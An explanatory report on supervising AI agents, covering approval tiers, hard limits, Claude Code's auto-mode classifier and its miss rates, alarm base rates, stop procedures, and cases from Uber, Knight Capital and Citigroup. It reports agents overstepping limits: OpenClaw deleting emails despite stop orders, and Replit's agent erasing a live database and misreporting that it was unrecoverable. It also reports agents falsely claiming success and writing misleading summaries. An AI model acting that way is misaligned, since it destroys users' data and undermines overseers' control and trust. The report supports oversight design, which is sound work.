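Major developers already sort actions into tiers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Claude Code sorts actions partly by reversibility. It edits files inside the project without a check because the user can review and undo those edits through version control.

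The best-known evidence for tiers is from medicine. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites a study of 2004 data from two hospitals, one of which used software that ranked drug interaction alerts by severity. Clinicians there accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital. Other differences between the hospitals could explain some of this gap, and the 100% rate may mean that the software didn't let clinicians override those alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that single-site studies have so far shown only that tiered alerts are feasible.

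A hard limit is stricter than a tier because the system enforces it and the person at the screen can't click past it. An instruction to the agent is not a hard limit, because the agent may not follow it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Claude Code's auto mode has a category of "hard denies", such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, which the automated check is designed never to approve. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Instead of relying on such checks, Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

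Hard limits work, but they can delay necessary actions, as a hospital trial showed. Penn Medicine tested an almost unavoidable block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with a common antibiotic. Clinicians who faced the block gave up on the prescription after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% among clinicians without it. After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites these delays as a reason to watch for unintended effects when designing alerts.

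Hard limits are usually less of a problem for a software company than for a hospital. If a limit stops a release from deleting more than a hundred customers, the deletion can wait until a second person lifts the limit. Limits on urgent repairs, such as restarting a failed service at night, need the most care.

### Letting software screen the actions first

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as Claude Code's default mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Actions such as reading files and editing the project go through without a check. A fast filter checks the rest for suspicious actions, and a slower second stage rechecks any it flags. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. When an action is blocked, the agent tries a safer approach. After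 three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

In tests described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But the two stages together also missed more, letting through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, compared with 6.6% for the first filter alone. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic later reported that the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after an outside firm, Apollo Research, helped find weaknesses.

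In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The user knows what they agreed to, but the software has to infer it. The experiment with 1,053 testers measured whether people noticed an obviously dangerous command, so it may understate what they can contribute when the question is what they meant.

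That suggests having the automated check block plainly dangerous actions and prompt the user about those that depend on what she wants. The prompt could state the effect: "You asked for a clean-up. This would also delete 14 shared branches. Did you want that?" This may have limited effect, because participants in Yan's second group were prompted about all seven unrequested actions, with a plain description of each, and approved 46% of them.

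## Watching a system that runs without asking

When an agent runs without approval prompts, its supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and do it, all before the harm is complete. If she takes too long to notice the problem, she may not act in time even if she understands it perfectly.

The time a supervisor has to intervene depends on how fast the system runs. If the deletion pipeline starts deleting the records of 6,000 lifetime subscribers at 200 a second, it finishes in 30 seconds, and a supervisor who needs a minute to stop it saves none of the records. At five a second, the deletion takes 20 minutes, and the same supervisor saves 95% of them.

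### What happens to people on watch

The best-known experiments on watching come from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who began them because British radar operators were missing signals late in their shifts. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer for two hours. It moved one small step every second but occasionally jumped two, and they pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and over a quarter in the later half hours, so most of the decline came early.

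*Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (See, Howe and colleagues, 1995) pooled 42 later studies. It found that people's ability to tell signals from other events could fall substantially during a watch, but how far it fell depended on the task, including how fast events arrived and what kind of judgment each required. Mackworth's percentages therefore don't apply to reading an agent's log, which is a different task from watching a pointer. Anthropic's testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, are a closer comparison, although they were answering prompts rather than reading a log.

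Watching also affects how well people understand what they see. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with a simulated expert system that did more of the deciding for some groups than for others. When the system failed and everyone had to decide alone, people who had worked with full automation took longer than those who had been deciding for themselves. They had taken in the basic information about as well but understood its meaning less well, so a supervisor in this position could know what was on her screen and still not see that the plan had gone wrong.

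Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. With more automation, people did better at routine work and had a lower workload, but they did worse when the automation failed. Their performance during failures dropped most when automation went from supplying information to choosing or carrying out actions. The experiments were mostly simulations and much shorter than a real job. Still, automation improves routine work, so a company that judges its oversight by ordinary days could miss how poorly people handle failures.

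Coding agents are on the riskier side of that line because they both choose actions and carry them out. Anthropic found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, people made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the execution decisions. A supervisor may therefore know the plan well but know little about how the agent carried it out.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

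On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had one human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash.

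| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and loses track of her movement at each switch | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
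| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies during that second.

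The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond, which is enough time. The operator's employer had made her solely responsible for emergencies, but the alert it gave her left only a fifth of a second, too little time to respond.

Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, a tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in more reliable systems, which suggests that improving a system may make it harder to supervise.

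Uber had removed other protections. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second person, who recorded unusual events and could have noticed a hazard or seen that the driver was looking at a phone. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator to run more cars. It also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, the manufacturer, that braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

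The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to that ranking. He argues that so many uneventful circuits made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that "automation complacency" puts the fault inside the operator's head. (He is not the Green who surveyed government oversight policies.)

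She chose to stream a show, and a loss of vigilance doesn't excuse that. But Uber had good reason to expect something like it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, even though it only occasionally checked the cameras facing them. Whoever deserves the blame, the design was bad because it depended on every operator staying alert through dozens of identical circuits.

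When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Such a camera would probably have caught the Tempe operator looking away early in her trip. But it can't detect the problem that Endsley and Kiris found, because a person can look at the road, or at a log, without understanding it.

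### How people supervise coding agents

Supervisors of coding agents usually have more than a few seconds to intervene, and their habits change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Half of all turns were shorter than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

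Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may simply have taken a while to change the setting.

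The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That could be fine, since most turns probably need no correction. But Anthropic counted only the interruptions, not the turns that needed one, so the rate doesn't show whether people interrupted the right turns. Suppose 20 turns in every 1,000 need stopping. Over 1,000 turns, one user interrupts 90, including 2 of the 20, and another interrupts 50, including 15 of the 20. The first user interrupts more often (9% of turns against 5%) but catches only 10% of the turns that needed stopping, while the second catches 75%.

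Many interruptions also seem to have had little to do with catching faults, judging by the reasons for them. In 32% of cases, people stepped in to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic's account of the study. A question from the agent is easier to handle than an emergency because the work has already paused. But only 11% of the agent's stops were requests for approval before an action, while 35% offered a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In the deletion pipeline, an agent that takes every missing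 renewal date to mean a closed account won't stop to ask whether the account is still open.

Among businesses that build their own products on Claude, people seemed to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action, and should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The poor record of approval prompts supports the first recommendation. Supporting the second would require evidence that people who are in a position to intervene do so when it matters. The Tempe operator was in that position and did not intervene in time.

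### How many alarms are real

Hardly anyone will read a log for hours waiting for a bad step, so many supervisors will rely on an automated monitor to alert them. Suppose one step in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. Over 10,000 steps:

- 10 steps are harmful, and the monitor flags 9 of them.
- 9,990 steps are sound, and the monitor flags about 200 of them.
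- Of about 209 alarms, 9 are real, or roughly 4%.

In general, if *h* is the share of steps that are harmful, *c* the monitor's catch rate and *a* its false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *h* × *c* / (*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *a*).

Improving the catch rate barely helps, because even if the monitor caught all ten harmful steps, under 5% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise that share to 31%. The length of the run also matters. If false alarms occur independently, a run of 100 sound steps has an 87% chance of setting off at least one, so the supervisor can infer almost nothing from an alarm about whether the run as a whole is in trouble.

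At three minutes per alarm, she would spend more than ten hours investigating 209 alarms to find nine harmful steps. Like the doctors who override prescribing alerts, she would probably start dismissing alarms. If she ignored half of them at random, the share of harmful steps caught would fall from 90% to 45%.

Designers can reduce false alarms by adding a second check, though the system will then miss more faults. The two-stage filter in Claude Code's auto mode is an example. At the error rates Anthropic measured, if one action in 1,000 were harmful, about 1% of the first stage's alarms would be real, compared with 17% for the two stages together. A person could reasonably be expected to investigate every alarm from the combined filter, but not every alarm from the first stage alone.

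Uber faced the same choice and accepted a silent one-second delay to avoid false alarms. After the crash it removed the delay, and the NTSB reports that the company saw no increase in false alarms. By then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so the result may not hold at the old speed.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many machines one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. It can be written as

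fan-out = (time an agent runs unattended / time each intervention takes) + 1.

If an agent can run for 20 minutes before it needs help, and helping takes 5 minutes, the fan-out is 20/5 + 1, or five. While one agent runs, the supervisor can help four others by the time the first needs her again.

This works only if the agents need help at different times. If all five need it at once, the last one waits 20 minutes. With the same averages but random timing, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 6 minutes before each 5-minute intervention. With three agents the average wait is a little over 2 minutes, and with ten it is at least 25. Waiting is safe if the agent has paused, but not if it is still deleting records.

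Switching between agents also takes time. If the supervisor needs three minutes to remember what an agent was doing, each intervention takes eight minutes, and the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.5. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, added such delays to a simulation of drone control. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators took time to notice that a drone needed attention.

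That last problem is likely to be worse with AI agents. Agents in the CURA tests usually claimed success when they had failed, so a supervisor who waits for an agent to ask for help will overestimate how long it can safely run alone. The unattended time in the formula has to be the time until the work goes wrong, and the supervisor may not know when that happens.

Anthropic's staff appear to be close to these limits. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

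In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) notes that the study behind these figures doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent does no harm from a safety point of view. The risk is that a company treats the wait as waste and presses people to answer faster, or lets the agents continue without them.

### A thousand agents and no supervisor

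Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem involved far more than five agents per person. In the first run, which it published in September 2026, one researcher and dozens of agents took 11 days to produce a proof that a computer could check from start to finish. If the researcher had spent 5 minutes on each of 50 agents in turn, each agent would have run for about four hours between interventions. In practice, people intervened much less. According to Anthropic, they occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, and they wrote none of the mathematics. The agents checked one another's statements.

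*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. A supervisor who stayed awake throughout would have had less than two minutes for each agent.

Instead, Anthropic relied on software. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions offline. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to judge whether an argument was valid.

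People did their work before the run started, supplying 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, and 47 results from the earlier proof. Human review mattered most at this stage because Lean could have accepted a correct proof of the wrong thing if a definition had been subtly wrong.

Carlini had a similar check in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, where 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents worked through nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention. Their compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system, a demanding test that needs no human judge.

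These projects show that the size of a team of agents depends less on human attention when software can reliably check the result. This is consistent with the fan-out formula, which concerns agents that need a person, because most of the agents here didn't need one. The deletion pipeline has no equivalent of Lean. Its tests contain the same mistake as its plan, so running more copies would delete the records faster without catching the error.

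Large teams of agents can also fail in ways that are hard to see in any single agent. Martin reports that early attempts at the first proof failed because agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, so agents could see which pieces were ready to work on. A supervisor reading one agent's log at a time might see each agent doing a sensible task but miss that two were doing the same one.

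### Summaries, traces and displays

A supervisor with several agents has to rely on something shorter than their full logs, usually a summary the agent wrote. Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026) describes a study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich of 5,851 developer sessions. The agents' closing summaries mentioned about one action in eleven, and readers who had only the summary could recover about a fifth of the log.

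A summary is supposed to leave things out, so the low share matters less than which actions are missing. The summaries drifted back towards the original plan most strongly in sessions where the agent had abandoned it. A supervisor would therefore be most misled when she most needed to know what had changed. The study's own validation check failed, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe the summaries as thin rather than false, and the exact figures deserve some caution.

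The full trace, or step-by-step record, includes the missing actions, but they aren't easy to find, as some of Zhou and colleagues' participants discovered when they searched for an agent's first mistake. Better displays can speed up the search, though Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results suggest that they can also increase false confidence. Hossain and colleagues' more informative approval prompts have shown the clearest benefit so far, but their volunteers judged one request at a time, and watching a continuous run may be harder.

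Building tools to monitor one's own agents, which employees at Anthropic have begun to do, is what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Such a tool could show signs that the system is having trouble. In Tempe, the driving system changed its classification of the pedestrian several times in under four seconds, while the tablet beside the operator displayed the route and the car's movement. A message about these changes would have been little use to the operator, because she would have had to look away from the road to read it. But a supervisor whose agent has changed its approach three times in ten minutes has enough time to read a warning and open the log.

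A display can also compare the agent's activity with a figure from another system. For the deletion pipeline, it could show the number of records deleted next to the number of closed accounts in the billing system. If 4,000 customers have closed their accounts and the number of deletions passes 4,000, the supervisor can tell that something is wrong without reading the code or the agent's summary.

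## Stopping the system and undoing its work

A supervisor who has spotted the faulty deletion still has to stop the pipeline before the damage becomes unacceptable:

time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < time to unacceptable harm.

Suppose the company could rebuild at most 100 lifetime subscribers' records by hand. If the release deletes five records a second, the harm becomes unacceptable after 20 seconds. If a supervisor takes 10 seconds to notice the alarm and 30 to decide, and the stop takes another 20 to work, the release deletes 300 records.

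She could hardly get three times faster, but the company can give her more time by slowing the deletions. At 1.5 records a second, she would lose only 90 in that minute. The whole job would take over an hour, which hardly matters for accounts that are supposed to be closed. The company could also hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, so that stopping the system within that time would prevent permanent loss.

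### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, and each has a rough equivalent in software.

| Category | What the machine does | Software equivalent | Main risk in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | Kill the process | Leaves work half done |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | Finish or cancel the work in progress, then shut down | Takes longer, and relies on the program to respond |
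| 2 | Stops under control and keeps power | Pause, with the current state saved | Can start again, with all its access intact |

Cutting the power isn't always safest. A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load if the current fails. Similarly, if someone kills the deletion pipeline after it has removed a customer's account but before it has cancelled her monthly payment, the company may keep charging her even though it no longer has her on record. A category 1 stop would let the program finish processing that customer before it shuts down.

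The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergencies, because a machine that still has power might move. The same reasoning applies to an agent that has stopped following instructions. A supervisor can use a pause button when she wants to check something, but in an emergency she needs a stop that works even if the agent ignores instructions.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million because it took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading system. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to an incomplete software installation.

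Knight's system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was installing new code that reused the switch for Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had not retested the function. During the installation, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders arrived with the switch on, seven servers ran the new code correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

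Staff had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. An internal system sent them 97 emails, starting at about 8:01, with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the flow of orders and didn't appear on the monitoring screen. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The system kept trading while they looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

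Knight's loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to $51 million and saved about $409 million. The saving might have been larger, because the failed fix increased the flow of bad orders partway through, so the first five minutes may have cost less than average. An automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit could have acted much sooner. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, and at the average rate it would have passed that limit in about a second.

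After 9:30, Knight's lack of a rule about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system was a bigger problem than detection. Its staff tried to understand the fault first, which was necessary for repairing the system, but they could have disconnected it as soon as they knew the orders were wrong.

### Halting a multi-stage system in order

Knight had to disconnect one system. Halting a multi-stage AI system takes more steps, and their order matters, because work may be under way in several places.

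1. Block new work. The supervisor stops the pipeline from accepting tasks and switches off anything that starts them automatically. Many servers restart a program whenever it crashes, so a process that she kills may be running again within seconds.
2. Revoke credentials. She withdraws the passwords and access tokens that let the agents reach the database, the email system and the payment service. This works even if she can't find every running agent. A connection may stay open after its password changes, so she has to close existing connections too.
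3. Handle queued and delegated jobs. The release stage may have put 50 batches of deletions in a queue, and an agent may have passed work to other agents or to an outside service. Killing the release stage cancels none of this. Holding each job is usually safest, though it may be better to finish a payment that is halfway through.
4. Preserve the logs. She copies the logs, the agents' messages and the contents of the queue before anyone restarts or reinstalls anything. Some agents run in temporary environments that disappear when they stop, taking with them the list of what they changed.
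5. Roll back or compensate. Rollback returns data to its state before an action. If the last backup dates from midnight and the deletion ran at noon, restoring the whole database would bring back the subscribers but erase everybody's orders from that morning, so the company should restore only the deleted records. An email or a completed payment has no rollback, and the company has to compensate with a correction or a refund. Knight couldn't take back its trades either, and lost its $460 million on the resulting positions.
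6. Decide who may restart. One named person should do this, once she knows the cause and has checked that the held jobs won't run twice.

A company that has prepared the first two steps can carry them out in seconds, and they prevent most further harm. It can take more time over the other steps, provided that nothing in the queue can still run. Knight's staff went straight to the fifth step and rolled back the code while the system was still trading. A company can learn whether its own procedure works only by rehearsing it.

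### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

A hard limit can stop an error in time even if nobody has noticed a problem, because it detects the error and blocks the action at the same moment. A mistaken order at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 was subject to both hard limits and ordinary warnings, so the two can be compared.

According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader at Citigroup's London firm wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

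The trader did check one figure before going on, a field that normally showed the order's total value. But a data feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, counts 65 of the 711 as hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all at once.

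| Control | Value it stopped | Could the trader click past it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft blocks in the pop-up | $0 | Yes |
| Hard blocks on individual shares | $248 billion | No |
| Final confirmation showing a total of $196 billion | $0 | Yes |
| Rejection by the trading system | $7 billion | No |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | No |
| The trader's own cancellation | $24.6 billion | – |
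| Nothing (shares sold) | $1.4 billion | – |

The automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order, and the warnings stopped none of it. Some of that was luck, since the $7 billion was orders with missing data or for markets closed that day. This is one trader on one morning, and the same warnings may well have prevented smaller mistakes on other days. But the pop-up had the faults of a bad approval prompt. It buried the important fact in a long list, and its warning about the size of the whole order showed only that the total was unavailable.

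Citigroup sold the $1.4 billion in about 14 minutes and lost $48 million. Several European share indices briefly fell during the sale. A hard limit on the total value of an order would have prevented the sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the European desk had none.

The European desk got the same $4 billion limit eleven days later. That limit is still almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so an order made ten times too large by a typing error would pass and trigger only a soft warning. A much lower limit would catch more mistakes but could also block large legitimate trades.

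The people monitoring the trading system reacted more slowly than the software. Within six seconds, the system had produced 284 alerts about oversized orders. Because of planned leave, the team that normally monitored these alerts had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk didn't escalate the alerts. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and didn't realise that its own firm was selling. A separate monitoring team, whose software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the order had ended.

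The Citigroup trader noticed the problem at 09:07, about ten minutes after selling began, and needed several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 09:10:30. The cancellation may therefore have taken a couple of minutes to take effect, when it should take seconds.

### Limits and kill functions in trading rules

Regulators require trading firms to have both hard limits and a way to stop. In the US, the market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look mistaken or duplicated. Knight broke this rule in 2012. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that these checks must be automated if any electronic system helps carry out a trade. They must also be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't raise its own limit. The equivalent for an AI agent would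 be a spending or deletion cap that the agent has no permission to edit.

The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have:

- maximum values and volumes for orders, and a maximum number of messages to an exchange
- a counter that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on
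- real-time alerts within five seconds of the event
- a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all orders that haven't yet been executed.

A counter of this kind could have stopped Power Peg even though nobody at Knight understood the fault. Before a firm sends an order that its limits have blocked, the risk management function has to verify it and a designated person has to authorise it. Citigroup's trader, by contrast, dismissed hundreds of soft warnings while acting alone.

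ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities markets regulator, allows the kill function to be a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset. To withdraw a subset, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. Without a similar record, a company with 50 agents would have to stop all 50 to stop one. The regulation also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, which resembles a category 1 stop more than an immediate power cut.

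Firms haven't always followed these rules. UK versions of them applied to Citigroup in 2022, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that compliance varied significantly among ten trading firms the FCA later reviewed.

### Telling an agent to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway, and her attempts to stop it also went wrong. Yue is the safety researcher in Yan's example.

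Willison (2026) reproduces posts by Meta's safety director about her OpenClaw agent and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then again to stop, in capital letters, but it kept running commands to clear out her old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped it by killing all the processes there. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails.

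Yue had used the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox. She believes her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction to wait was lost as a result. In compaction, the software compresses earlier parts of a conversation because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. Yue said she hadn't worked out everything that went wrong.

An instruction to an agent works only if the model processes it, gives it enough weight and acts on it. It can fail if the software drops the text, the model misinterprets it, or a new message has to wait until the current series of commands has finished. It also depends on the component that is already malfunctioning. A control outside the agent avoids these weaknesses, though it can have faults of its own. A killed process can't run another command, however the model has interpreted its instructions. If the agent's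 credential is revoked, it can keep issuing commands, but the mail server will refuse them. If Yue's email provider had let her withdraw the agent's access from her phone, she could have done that faster than running to the computer.

Days later, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognises more stop phrases in software, so that stopping doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The new list includes "do not do that" and "stop openclaw", which match two of Yue's messages. The phrase has to be the whole message, so her other attempt, "Stop don't do anything", probably still wouldn't work. With a stop button, users wouldn't have to guess the right words.

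The agent's own remedy was weaker. It told Yue that it had saved what it called a hard rule to its memory, to show her a plan and get her approval before acting. This rule is only another instruction to the model. If she had given the agent permission to read and label emails but not to delete them, it could not have deleted any, even if it had lost every instruction.

In a similar case in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that the coding agent of Replit, a company that hosts software projects, had erased his live database, although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Dhanorkar and colleagues list Replit's database erasures among irreversible errors, and the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. Someone trying to undo an agent's work should therefore test the rollback instead of asking the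 agent whether it is possible. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a program's code would no longer be working on its customers' data.

### The cord that any worker can pull

All these stops depend on someone being willing to use them. To address this, Toyota lets any assembly-line worker who sees a problem call a team leader by pulling a cord, or pressing the button that has replaced it in some plants. The leader has until the car reaches the end of that worker's station, typically about a minute, to solve the problem or decide it can wait. If the leader does neither, the line stops. A worker therefore doesn't have to be sure a stop is justified before pulling the cord.

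In a 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that workers each pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. The study covers one plant and doesn't compare production with and without a cord, so it can't show how many defects the cord prevented. It suggests that people will use a stop often if a pull quickly brings help.

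A software company could copy this design. Anyone who doubts a change could hold it at the next stage and call an engineer. The whole pipeline would stop unless the engineer cleared the change within ten minutes. If the next action is irreversible, such as deleting data, the hold has to come before it, because otherwise the system could keep deleting data during those ten minutes.

False stops often cost less than people fear. Stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a real fault, multiplied by the loss the stop would avoid, exceeds the cost of stopping. If a pause costs $500 in delays and a wrong deletion would cost $100,000, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.5%, so the company would break even if 199 of every 200 pauses were false.

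These stops can still add up. If 20 employees each stopped the pipeline for half an hour once a week, the company would lose ten hours a week. If they called for help first and only one call in twelve led to a stop, as in Kentucky, the loss would fall to about 50 minutes, plus the engineers' time.

Frequent false stops can also lead a company to loosen its controls. Citigroup's trading system suspended orders in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. The firm raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, and didn't review it until after the mistaken order more than two years later. According to the FCA, the control would have suspended more of the order at 5%. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, recommends a process for returning temporarily raised credit limits to their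 original values. A company that loosens a limit on its agents for a busy week could set the old value to return automatically the following Monday.

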